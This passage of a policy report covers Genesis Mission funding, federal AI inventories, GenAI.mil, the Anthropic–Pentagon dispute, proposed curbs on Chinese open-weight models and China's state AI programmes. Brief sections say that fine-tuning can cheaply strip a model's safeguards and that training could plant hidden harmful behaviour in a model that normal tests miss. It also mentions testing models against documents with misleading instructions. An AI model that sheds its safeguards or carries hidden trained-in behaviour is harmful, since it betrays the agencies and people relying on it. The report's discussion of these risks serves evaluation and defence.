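The executive order provided no money. In December 2025 the department announced its first awards, worth $320 million, mostly for the national laboratories. Zhang notes that the awards appeared to combine new work with existing plans, since the department had opened some of the competitions in 2024. Part of the money came from a tax and spending law of July 2025, which gave the department $150 million for AI in civilian science and $115 million for AI at its nuclear weapons agency.

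In March 2026 the department invited applications for another $293 million. It offered Phase I awards of $500,000 to $750,000 and Phase II awards of $6 million to $15 million over three years, according to Liu (2026), in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*. It received more than 5,000 applications, according to Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*.

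Two announcements on 22 July are easy to confuse. In the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026), officials named 278 winners of the March competition. In the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), they described commitments from more than 15 agencies. Skinner (2026) ran the two together and wrote that the 278 awards would share up to $5 billion, which would make the average award about $18 million. The awards actually came from the March competition, so the average is

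$293 million ÷ 278 ≈ $1.05 million

Most winners will get less than that. One project, Prometheus, accounts for $60 million over three years. Idaho National Laboratory leads the project and hopes to halve reactors' development time and operating costs, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026). None of the 278 was guaranteed money in July, because the department could still cancel a selection during negotiations.

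In October the department added 12 Phase II awards worth $159 million, or about $13 million each, and six small ones. That brought the first year's total to $434 million for 297 grants, according to UA.News' *US Department of Energy announces 12 AI grants worth $159 million*. Excluding Prometheus and the 12 new Phase II awards, the other 284 grants total $215 million, or about $757,000 each. That average is close to the Phase I maximum, so the typical Genesis project is a small nine-month study.

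The $5 billion is much harder to break down. The White House counted research awards, funding competitions, datasets and facilities towards it, but did not specify how much each agency would spend or in which years. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the money would come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. He also said that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027.

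The total may include spending from before the mission existed. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Highlights Scientific Leadership Supporting the Genesis Mission* (2026) counts about $110 million for data and research in fiscal years 2025 and 2026 as the department's contribution. Fiscal 2025 ended on 30 September 2025, eight weeks before the mission began.

Japan became the Genesis Mission's first foreign partner in June 2026. In the Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership*, the two governments said they planned to invest $500 million each over five years, with 11 joint teams. Gil explained in FedScoop's *US, Japan enter $1B strategic partnership to fuel Genesis Mission efforts* that the figure reflected computing, data, facilities and expertise, so it is not simply $500 million in cash for American laboratories.

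| Date | Amount | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $265 million | New money from Congress, approved before the mission began |
| December 2025 | $320 million | Partly the July 2025 law, partly existing programmes |
| March 2026 | $293 million | Mostly the Energy Department's regular research budget |
| June 2026 | $1 billion over five years | Half from Japan and half from the United States, including facilities |
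| July 2026 | More than $5 billion | More than 15 agencies, with no published breakdown |
| By November 2026 | $2.5 billion | Companies, in computing, access to models and other support |

These sums overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice. Only the $265 million is clearly new federal money. The December awards and the March competition together came to $613 million, so even if the department had put all the new money into them, more than half of their funding would still have come from existing budgets. IFP likewise concludes that most of the money comes from regular appropriations, especially those of the department's Office of Science, which has about $8 billion a year. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood believes the department took the $293 million from its research offices, relabelled it as Genesis money and made those offices compete to get it back.

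Congress has not yet set funding for fiscal 2027, which began in October. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for a new Office of AI and Quantum, which would support the mission and build AI supercomputers. Both chambers rejected that request, according to FedScoop. A Senate committee's draft bill would instead allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work in three offices. A temporary law funds the department at 2026 levels until 11 December.

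If the agencies spent the whole $5 billion in one year, that would be about 0.016% of US GDP, one twenty-fifth of the Manhattan Project's peak share. The Energy Department's own $434 million is about 0.0014% of GDP, less than Strategic Computing's annual share in the 1980s.

### Companies and machines

Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) lists Microsoft, Google, AMD, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia among the partners. Companies and universities can also join a consortium, whose members offer computing power, expertise or the use of AI models in return for access to the department's data and facilities. The consortium had about 40 members in July 2026 and about 70 in November.

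In July the Department of Energy (2026) valued the consortium's commitments at more than $800 million, and by November the total from industry had reached $2.5 billion. The value of these contributions depends on how the partners price them. A company that offers $10 million of access to its models, priced at what it charges customers, may spend much less to provide it. In return, the department offers scientific data that companies want and can't find on the internet. IFP thinks the partnerships will be worthwhile if government scientists learn from the companies, but not if the department only hands over its data and expertise.

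Lockwood lists three supercomputers that carry the Genesis name. He gives chip counts for two, and in October 2025 Nvidia announced the number planned for the third, Solstice. The table compares them with SpaceX's Colossus 2 and counts each Genesis chip as about 2.5 H100s.

| Machine | Location | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | About 10,000 from AMD | 25,000 |
| Equinox | Argonne | About 10,000 from Nvidia | 25,000 |
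| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 from Nvidia (planned) | 250,000 |
| Colossus 2 | Private site | Various | About 1.2 million |

Lux and Equinox together have about 4% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Solstice would raise the Genesis total to about a quarter of Colossus 2's capacity, if Colossus 2 did not grow in the meantime.

Solstice has about as many chips as OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra, so a team that had the machine to itself for three months could attempt a training run of similar size. That would make it one of the few machines on government land able to train a frontier model. But hundreds of research teams share Solstice, so it can't spend three months on one job unless somebody has the authority to suspend the other teams' access.

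The department may not own all of this hardware. IFP describes the two Argonne machines as new Energy Department supercomputers, whereas Lockwood describes Lux and Solstice as Oracle Cloud systems. A cloud supplier usually keeps the hardware and gives the customer time on it. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration touts Genesis Mission to try and win the AI race* cites a White House source as saying that Nvidia, AMD, HP and Dell had agreed to build facilities inside the national laboratories. A machine can therefore be on government land without being fully under government control, and the contract determines who gets priority.

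According to Liu, Gil has complained about a gap in the government's AI computing capacity. IFP doubts the department can close the gap, because companies spend so much more, and suggests the department might be more useful as a coordinator that takes on risky early work.

### Does Genesis take money from other research?

Bill Foster, a Democratic member of the House Science Committee, complained in June 2026 of a "Genesis tax" on the department's other research. According to Zhang, Wright replied that the mission took nothing away from those programmes because AI tools are useful in every field of science. This does not quite address Foster's complaint, because a physicist who loses a grant may get a better tool but still have no money to pay a research student to use it.

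Riddle (2026), in *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science*, describes the case of Farren Isaacs, a biologist at Yale. In January, Isaacs learned that the federal programme whose grant he was trying to renew would end. He then won a Genesis award because his laboratory already used AI to design genomes. A colleague whose work had no obvious use for AI could not have won one.

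The administration's budget request for 2027 would shift money much further:

- **NSF:** its budget would fall from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion, according to Liu. The foundation is the government's main source of money for basic science, and has paid for AI research for decades.
- **Biological and environmental research:** this Energy Department programme would lose 54%. Wright defended the cut partly by saying that Genesis would make hurricane forecasts much better.
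- **Basic energy sciences:** research funding would fall by 38%, from $930 million to $574 million, according to the university association AAU.
- **Computing research:** the department's computing division would lose only 1% overall, by AIP's account, but AAU calculates that its research funding would fall by 31%. Even some of the mathematics and computer science behind AI would therefore lose money.

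The proposed NSF cut of $4.8 billion is nearly as large as all the funding the White House announced for Genesis. Asad Ramzanali, a former official in the Biden White House, told Liu that the Genesis awards were good but could not replace the NSF's work, because future advances in AI may come from biologists or mathematicians as well as AI researchers.

Congress can refuse these requests. In January 2026, El País reported that Congress had largely reversed the science cuts Trump proposed for that year. The charge that the department has already moved money into Genesis is based on the first year's awards, most of which came from regular appropriations, and not on the 2027 budget.

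In an interview with Zhang (2026), published on 20 November as *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. The same month he told FedScoop that the mission was "limited by funding" and that he was asking Congress for more. If Congress agrees, the mission could grow without taking money from other research. But the funding so far supports the critics' main point, because a department with a fixed budget has less for other competitions each time it holds one for Genesis.

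How much harm this does depends on who wins the money. Suppose a fusion laboratory loses a $1 million grant and then wins $1 million from Genesis. Its budget is unchanged, but it now has to use AI and work on one of the department's chosen challenges. If the idea is good, the country has gained something at no extra cost. The greatest losses would be in fields with too little data for AI to help much. IFP thinks these fields will still need ordinary support.

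### How centralised is it?

Genesis centralises what researchers share. The Energy Department builds the platform, sets data standards, chooses the challenges and runs its own competitions, while the White House coordinates the other agencies. A scientist at any of the 17 laboratories can in principle use the same datasets and AI tools, whereas each laboratory used to manage its own.

The research itself is a distributed effort. Universities lead 168 of the 278 projects chosen in July, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations four. In total, 342 institutions take part. The teams also use very different methods. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes some of their projects. The company Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building a digital twin of its experimental fusion machine,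 the University of California San Diego is expanding a database of RNA structures fivefold to train new models, and Fermilab is designing microchips that can survive radiation and extreme cold.

The teams are trying to make different things, so these projects are not parallel attempts of the kind that Nelson recommended for a new fighter. A success at Fermilab would not make up for a failure in San Diego. The variety makes it likely that some projects will produce something useful, but it does not much improve the chance of reaching any single goal.

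Even the priorities are only loosely centralised. The department has 26 challenges, its March competition listed 21 areas that only partly matched them, and the White House announced another overlapping list in July. IFP points out that the Manhattan Project had one goal, and recommends that the department concentrate on a few. It admits that this would be politically difficult, because laboratories left off the final list would object, and so would their members of Congress.

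Gil also has much less authority than Groves had. He directs the mission within the Energy Department, but most of the $5 billion comes through other agencies, which have their own heads and responsibilities. He could still concentrate the department's part of the effort, most easily by giving one team the whole of Solstice for several months. So far the department has instead offered every award winner access to the platform.

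## How US agencies and armed forces use commercial and open-weight models

Outside the Genesis Mission, much of the federal government's AI work is routine, such as summarising documents, answering telephone calls and detecting intruders on agency networks. Most agencies must report their uses of AI every year to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB's inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses in 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*.

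### What the federal inventory counts

A "use" is a task for which an agency uses AI or plans to. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, has separate entries for summarising clinical data, a voice system in its call centres, and security software that detects unusual network behaviour and can respond automatically.

An entry in the 2024 inventory may describe something that does not exist yet. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), by GAO, the office that audits agencies for Congress, sets out the inventory's official stages, which end with retirement. The first stage required only that someone had expressed a need and written down the purpose and main requirements. GAO examined 282 uses of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, at 11 agencies. Of these, 84 were at the first stage and agencies were still buying or developing another 75, so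 more than half had not reached testing.

Federal agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of the 3,611 AI uses listed in the 2025 inventory, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The smaller figure is a better measure of how much AI the agencies were running, although it still includes small trials.

Growth since 2024 is either 105% or 69%, depending on the starting point. OMB compares the new total with 1,757 uses in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports the lower rate, which matches the 2,133 uses that agencies had listed by December 2024:

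3,611 ÷ 1,757 ≈ 2.05, or growth of 105%

3,611 ÷ 2,133 ≈ 1.69, or growth of 69%

The gap of 376 entries may come from later corrections or from changes in what agencies had to count. Officials at NASA and the Department of Energy told GAO that their totals fell between 2023 and 2024 because of a clearer definition of research and development. Brookings thinks clearer guidance also explains some of the growth since then. Brookings counts 41 agencies with uses to report, rather than 56, possibly because the other 15 had nothing to list.

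The inventory leaves out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which are exempt. Other agencies can omit national security uses. Brookings notes that the inventory also excludes AI used by the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team. An analyst therefore cannot use it to estimate the total size of the government's AI work.

The number of reported uses is a poor guide to how widely an agency uses AI. An agency that gives one chatbot to 50,000 employees could report a single use, while another with twenty trials of ten people each would report twenty. One product can also account for many uses, as Microsoft's Copilot assistant does by appearing in 102 entries. NASA reported 425 uses, while the Social Security Administration, which pays benefits to about 70 million people, reported about 33, judging by Brookings' percentages.

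The inventory is more useful for showing how agencies organise the work. Five agencies account for just over half of the entries, but each project has its own purpose and often its own supplier. About 1,600 entries list the system's developer. Contractors worked on 63% of those systems, and on 72% of the fully deployed ones. Brookings suggests that agencies may be able to build a prototype themselves but need a company to turn it into a working service.

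OMB has limited control over these uses. It requires agencies to describe their safeguards for "high-impact" uses, in which AI is the main basis for a decision or action, but agencies left out some of the required information for more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation.

### Building on an open-weight model

In September 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, announced an arrangement for federal agencies to use Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. Llama was already free, so GSA had no price to negotiate. It checked that the models met federal requirements, so agencies did not have to repeat that work. GSA said that agencies would keep full control over their data and depend less on closed suppliers. Its approval is not a measure of how many agencies use Llama.

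Two months later, WIRED reported that defence contractors were testing gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models. Agencies have published little about how they put such models into service, so some of the best-documented examples of each step come from companies or involve closed models.

Engineers first choose a model and download it, after checking its licence, the languages it handles and whether its parameters will fit into the memory of the agency's chips. A model with 120 billion parameters at two bytes each needs 240 gigabytes, or at least three chips with 80 gigabytes each. Engineers can round the parameters to half a byte each, usually with some loss of accuracy. The model then takes up 60 gigabytes and fits on one chip, with some space left for users' questions and documents. A model with a trillion parameters would need at least seven such chips even after rounding.

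A security team then examines the files. It can compute each file's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the file is altered, and compare it with the one the developer published. It should also reject file formats that can hide a program inside the weights. DoorDash, a food delivery company that uses Chinese open-weight models, told congressional investigators that it takes both precautions and treats all model output as untrusted. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, found these measures reassuring. The file checks can show that a file is intact and contains no ordinary malware, but the model could still have learned harmful behaviour in training.

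Next, engineers install the model on the agency's own servers. If the network is air-gapped, staff have to carry in the files and every update on approved storage devices. The agency also needs software to run the model, a record of what it does, and user accounts to control who may see what, because the model has no access controls of its own.

To answer questions about an agency's work, a model needs the agency's internal documents. Usually a search program finds passages related to the user's question and adds them to the model's input. This works with both open and closed models. The Army's chatbot, Staff Sgt. Star, uses a collection of approved procedures to answer recruiters' questions, such as which waiver an applicant needs. Its developers built it in less than three months, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*.

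The search program must respect each user's permissions, but that may not be enough to protect sensitive information. Garrett Lee, of the software company Broadcom, gave the example of a system with access to maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment plans. If someone asked which military units are likely to have problems in the next 60 days, the answer might be more sensitive than any of the documents, because none of them contains that assessment.

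Fine-tuning comes later, if at all. It suits things that change slowly, such as the format of an intelligence summary or the meaning of military abbreviations. When rules change every month, replacing a document in the search collection is easier than retraining the model. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) estimates would cost only a few thousand dollars in compute. An army might want a model that answers more questions about weapons, but the same training could make it more likely to help with things the army forbids.

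Evaluation therefore has to follow every significant change. The agency writes questions based on its real work, has specialists mark the answers, and compares the new version with the old one. If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, the usual 95% margin of error is about

2 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 100) = 0.06

or six percentage points. The test could not reliably distinguish that model from one that gets 87% right. With 900 questions, the margin falls to two points. Such a test also has to include questions that the model should refuse, and documents that contain misleading instructions.

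### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, has set up a common platform for its 3 million employees and contractors. If several hundred offices each went through those steps separately, they would repeat a lot of work and many would do it badly. The platform, GenAI.mil, started on 9 December 2025 with Gemini for Government, a special version of Google's model. According to Joint Base San Antonio, it was approved for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret.

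*The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the abrupt launch of the Pentagon's AI platform. Workers saw a pop-up that read "I want YOU to use AI", and some in one Army office wondered whether hackers had sent it. In a memo, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told everyone to start using the platform immediately.

Most military services soon chose GenAI.mil as their preferred AI platform. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and a government version of Grok, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Both were cleared for sensitive unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). One defence official preferred Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for working with text, and wanted staff to have a choice.

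Preparing ChatGPT for GenAI.mil took from February to August. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* describes how the Defense Information Systems Agency builds a separate environment for each model, finding computers, tracking users' permissions and assembling data. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency looks for ways that an attacker could get in or the model could get out. An agency that installs an open-weight model needs similar checks, but the Pentagon can do them once for everyone on GenAI.mil.

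The published user numbers for GenAI.mil have grown quickly, but they do not all measure the same thing. The platform had 80,000 users at launch, according to *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026). About two months later, a Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that it had had 1.1 million unique users to date, a running total that includes anyone who tried it once and never returned. The number passed 1.2 million in April (DefenseScoop, 2026) and had reached 1.5 million by June, according to *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (DefenseScoop, 2026).

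The 1.5 million people whom Constantin calls "daily users" almost certainly did not all use the platform every day. The Department of War said that more than 1.6 million people had used it in its first six months and had sent it tens of millions of prompts. If 1.5 million people had each sent one prompt a day, they would have sent 45 million in a single month. If "tens of millions" meant 50 million, the average user sent about 31 prompts in six months, or slightly more than one a week, though some people probably used it constantly and many hardly at all.

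In September the Pentagon gave a more useful figure, a weekly count of users. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a count equal to about two-thirds of the workforce. This exceeded the running total of 1.7 million that the department had given at the end of August. Either use grew very fast after ChatGPT and Grok arrived, or the department counted users differently for the two figures. Neither figure measures how much the platform helped.

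Individual projects provide some evidence of that. A team from the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force worked with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, and built an AI agent, a program that carries out a series of steps by itself. The agent cut the time for one cybersecurity task from 100 hours to 15, according to the task force's leader, Captain Ryan Hetrick. Another agent cut a reporting task for the football World Cup from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Both figures, reported by MeriTalk, come from the team that built the tools and concern tasks it chose, so they are probably better than typical results.

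GenAI.mil therefore centralises accounts, security checks and the choice of models, while the work is distributed. By the summer, staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, too many for officials in Washington to have planned. The platform is also not meant for every military purpose. OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Nextgov that they did not want to use OpenAI's models for combat, and OpenAI said ChatGPT was unsuitable anyway because it needs computing power and a good connection.

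### The newest model or independence from its supplier

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts of up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Together they are worth up to $800 million, about two-thirds of what US investors in AI infrastructure were spending each day in early 2026. The contracts give the armed forces access to models that would cost far more to develop, but also make them depend on companies that may have their own views about how armed forces should use AI.

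In early 2026, contract negotiations between Anthropic and the Pentagon became a public dispute over how the military could use the company's Claude models. Anthropic wanted guarantees that the Pentagon would not use them for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons, which can kill without a person's decision. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use the models for any lawful purpose. In February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology by the end of September, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk.

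The order also applied to civilian agencies. Claude had 25 entries in the federal inventory, mostly at the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services. Both departments could lose the tool because of a dispute between its supplier and another department.

Anthropic sued, and the courts have reached different conclusions. In August a federal judge in California ruled against the designation, calling the Pentagon's actions "illegal and baseless", as Vincent reported. On 25 September an appeals court upheld, by two to one, a parallel designation under a different law. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's view that Anthropic's ability to influence its models is a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood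 in mid-November.

That reasoning could apply to almost any closed model. An open-weight model run on the government's own servers avoids the problem, but the best open-weight models are usually some months behind the best closed ones.

Some arrangements fall between the two. The Pentagon's version of ChatGPT runs in a separate environment, and OpenAI does not train its models on the data. In early 2025 OpenAI was even preparing to run its closed o-series models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. The main options compare roughly as follows:

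| | Closed model as an ordinary online service | Closed model in a government environment | Open-weight model on the agency's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to new models | Fastest | Slower, because of security checks | Depends on what developers release |
| Control over changes | Supplier | Depends on the contract | Agency |
| Limits on use | Supplier's terms | Negotiated terms | Licence, which may be permissive |
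| Engineering | Mostly the supplier | Shared | Agency or its contractor |

After the dispute, the Pentagon added more closed models instead of moving its everyday work to open-weight ones, and said it wanted to avoid depending on a single vendor. If one supplier leaves, staff can switch to another, although they may have to rebuild and test the agents they made for the first. Using several vendors gives less protection if several of them adopt the same restrictions. Open-weight models remain more attractive for a ship or a secret laboratory without a reliable connection, where the newest online model may be of no use.

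### What the House report would bar

Having its own copy of a model protects an agency from the supplier, but the government can still order the agency to stop using it. On 24 July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop buying products from DeepSeek, whose open-weight models the Chinese army also uses, and to remove any they had. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* explains that the order also covers other companies' tools based on DeepSeek, and that agencies can apply for exceptions. The government did not publish the order until October. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the Department of War and the director of national intelligence issued separate orders.

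The DeepSeek ban also applies to contractors. According to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), an account by lawyers, many companies with civilian government contracts must check whether they or their subcontractors have used DeepSeek in that work, and must report any use within three business days of finding it.

On 20 November, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, proposed going much further. They had spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. Their report would extend the restrictions from DeepSeek to Chinese-developed models in general, and would:

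- bar them from federal computer systems
- bar contractors from using them in federal work
- remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, such as power or water systems
- stop recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from spending the money on them

Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* gives this list of recommendations, which Congress or the agencies would have to act on. They would not stop a private company from using a Chinese model in work unrelated to the government. A complete ban would be harder to defend in court, because anyone can download the models and publishing them may count as protected speech. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* attributes this argument to Kyle Chan of Brookings.

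The case for a ban depends partly on how people use the models. Homeland Security objected that DeepSeek stores data in China, where the authorities could demand it. That is a serious problem for an agency that uses DeepSeek's online service, but it does not apply in the same way to a downloaded copy on an air-gapped American server.

The chairmen's other concern, that training could make a model behave badly in ways that normal tests miss, does apply to downloaded copies. Uren finds this part of the report vague because any AI system can have hidden flaws and users should take precautions wherever a model was made. But a government has good reason to worry more about a model from a country that might benefit from such a flaw. An agency could limit the damage by giving the model little access to other systems, or avoid the risk by choosing an American model.

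That choice may mean a weaker or more expensive model. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that the United States has no open-weight model that competes at the price and performance customers want. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones through online services, although Uren points out that the report did not compare the costs of running models on private servers. In July the committee had acknowledged that Chinese models also help companies avoid relying on a few closed suppliers, an advantage GSA had claimed for Llama.

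The chairmen therefore also want a national programme to develop American open-weight models. It would offer public computing power, shared testing and lawful access to leading American models for use in training, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Such a programme could support several developers without becoming a single national project.

Enforcing the proposed ban would be difficult because developers can modify a model, rename it and build it into another product. Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A contractor's programmers could therefore use a Chinese model without realising it. The chairmen recommend an "AI bill of materials" listing the models in a product. Mint reports that Cursor, which SpaceX bought in August, told the committees it would look into phasing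 out Chinese models.

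## China's state AI research: one plan, many laboratories

The Chinese models that American officials want to restrict come mostly from private companies, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. But China's government has had a national AI plan since 2017, funds several large laboratories and has put public money into thousands of AI companies. Some analysts believe the government has made AGI a state goal and is organising the country to reach it. Others describe provinces, ministries and companies competing for money, researchers and chips.

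### The national plan

The State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (Zeng, 2020) gives its main targets: an AI industry worth 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion (about $150 billion) by 2030, when China is meant to be the leading AI power. The industry had passed 1.2 trillion yuan by late 2026, according to Global Times, a state-run newspaper, although officials may not have counted the same companies as in 2017. Unlike the Manhattan Project's goal, a target for the size of an industry doesn't commit anyone to building a particular machine.

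Zeng argues that the plan largely gave national status to work that local governments had already begun. Fourteen provinces had published 20 AI plans in 2015 and 2016. All of them issued more after July 2017, and some renamed existing plans to claim central support. Many provinces were seeking money, although from abroad they seemed to be obeying an order.

China's closest equivalent to a single command for research is the Central Science and Technology Commission, a Communist Party body created in 2023 and led by Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang. But it covers all of science and technology, and the ministries below it run their own AI programmes.

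The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) calls for "extraordinary measures" on key technologies, including chips. China's programme to build advanced chip-making machines is part of that effort. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026) describes a different approach to AI models. The government reserves heavy and security-sensitive industries for state-owned companies and leaves fast-moving fields such as AI to private ones, which it steers through incentives and political oversight.

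In August 2025 the State Council also issued the AI+ plan, which aims to spread AI through the whole economy. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes AI+ as mainly a signal to rally support. The central government announces what it wants, local governments and private investors supply much of the money, and many of the resulting projects fail while some succeed. A 2026 study by the legal scholars Xinhua Fu and Tao Huang likens the system to federalism. Portfolio's *Nem úgy működik a kínai AI-gépezet, ahogy Washingtonból látszik* (2026) reports that they found the central government mostly sets limits on security, ethics and data, while cities and provinces promote the industry.

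### Public laboratories

Four of the best-known public laboratories have different backers and different jobs:

| Laboratory | Main public backers | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Beijing's city government and the science ministry | Large models, and software that runs on many kinds of chip |
| Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) | Beijing's city government and the science and education ministries | AGI through agents that learn from their surroundings |
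| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Shanghai's city government | Large models and national standards |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory | The governments of Guangdong province and the city of Shenzhen | Large models and a network of computing centres |

Peng Cheng Laboratory says on its website that it implements the whole-nation system (*juguo tizhi*), the Chinese doctrine of concentrating state resources on a chosen strategic goal. It has done this by bringing organisations together. MERICS's *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization* describes how the laboratory's computers helped Huawei develop the PanGu language models, and how the laboratory worked with Baidu on a way to train models across several computing centres. Shanghai AI Laboratory has a similar role in standards. In July 2023 the government chose six companies, including Baidu, Huawei and Alibaba, to draft national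 standards for large language models under the laboratory's leadership, though the companies continued to develop rival models.

### Provincial programmes and subsidised compute

Provinces run smaller versions of the national programme. Guangdong's *2020～2021年度广东省重点领域研发计划“新一代人工智能”重大专项申报指南*, a call for research proposals, used the same "new generation AI" name. It listed 13 topics, with funding for at most 15 projects.

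In *Forged in a Knife Fight*, an article in War on the Rocks, Lin (2026) writes that more than 30 provincial-level governments now back their own preferred companies. Some invest in companies based in other provinces. Lin notes that Anhui's government justifies the spending in its AI plan by citing competition with other regions, rather than national security or instructions from Beijing.

Local governments also subsidise compute, often with vouchers that companies can spend at approved data centres. MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence* puts the subsidy at 1 million to 10 million yuan a year for each organisation, depending on the place. The national government has also begun to fund vouchers with money from government bonds, an official told China Daily (2025).

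Even the largest of these vouchers would not pay for training a frontier model. If a company received 10 million yuan, or about $1.5 million, and rented H100s for $2 an hour each, it could run about 85 of them for a year. At 40% utilisation, they would perform about 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. That is enough to fine-tune a model or to serve a small company's customers. Some subsidies are larger. At a technology park outside Beijing, the city offers companies free compute worth tens of millions of dollars, according to enikos.gr's *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*, a summary of a New York Times article from September 2026.

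RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) predicts that state support will speed up Chinese AI, especially through research, training and subsidised compute, but says officials allocate chips to companies inefficiently. A province that gives 50 companies a few dozen chips each may help all of them without enabling any to train a large model.

### Where the megaproject's money went

China's government calls its most ambitious research programmes "megaprojects". Some have developed a single product, such as the C919 airliner. The AI megaproject, which the government announced as part of its plans for 2030, has been a series of competitions for research grants.

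The terms appear in China's Ministry of Science and Technology's *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2018年度项目申报指南*, the first call for proposals, and in the ministry's 2020 call, its 2021 call and its 2022 call:

| Call | Research tasks | Central budget (million yuan) | Average per task (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 16 | 870 | 54 |
| 2020 | 22 | 560 | 25 |
| 2021 | 21 | 534 | 25 |
| 2022 | 16 | 472 | 30 |
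| Total | 75 | 2,436 | 32 |

The total is about $360 million, a little above the often quoted $300 million. In 2020 the ministry planned to support one or two projects for most tasks. If it did the same in other years, it funded roughly 75 to 150 projects. Each could have up to five parts and involve up to ten institutions, and would last three to five years. If one project received the average of 32 million yuan and divided it equally among ten institutions over four years, each institution would get about $120,000 a year, which might pay for a few researchers.

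In 2021 the ministry also required most applied projects to raise at least two yuan from other sources for every yuan of central funding. A project to build a system for diagnosing livestock diseases had to raise four. This money could come from companies or local governments. It made the whole programme larger than its central budget, but it also gave more organisations a say in the work.

The tasks were too varied to form one project. In 2018 they included new kinds of neural network, decision-making in games where players lack full information, group intelligence, robots that handle objects precisely, and standards for AI chips. In *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D*, Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020) found that universities or government institutes led all but two of the projects chosen that year. They counted only ten of the 16 tasks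 as mainly AI by the US government's definition.

Even if the ministry had spent all $360 million on one machine, it would have bought only about 10,000 chips at the price per chip that xAI paid for Colossus. Most of the megaproject's money went to small projects, as did most of the Energy Department's awards under the Genesis Mission, which totalled more than $360 million in their first year.

The competitions have continued under a slightly different name. In November 2025, officials published guidelines for another round, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Application guidelines released for first-batch 2025 projects under China's AI initiative* (2025). NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on “Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence”* (2026) describes a round that opened in June 2026, with the same limits of five parts and ten institutions.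 Applicants have to log in to see the full guide, so outsiders know less about the newer rounds than about the first.

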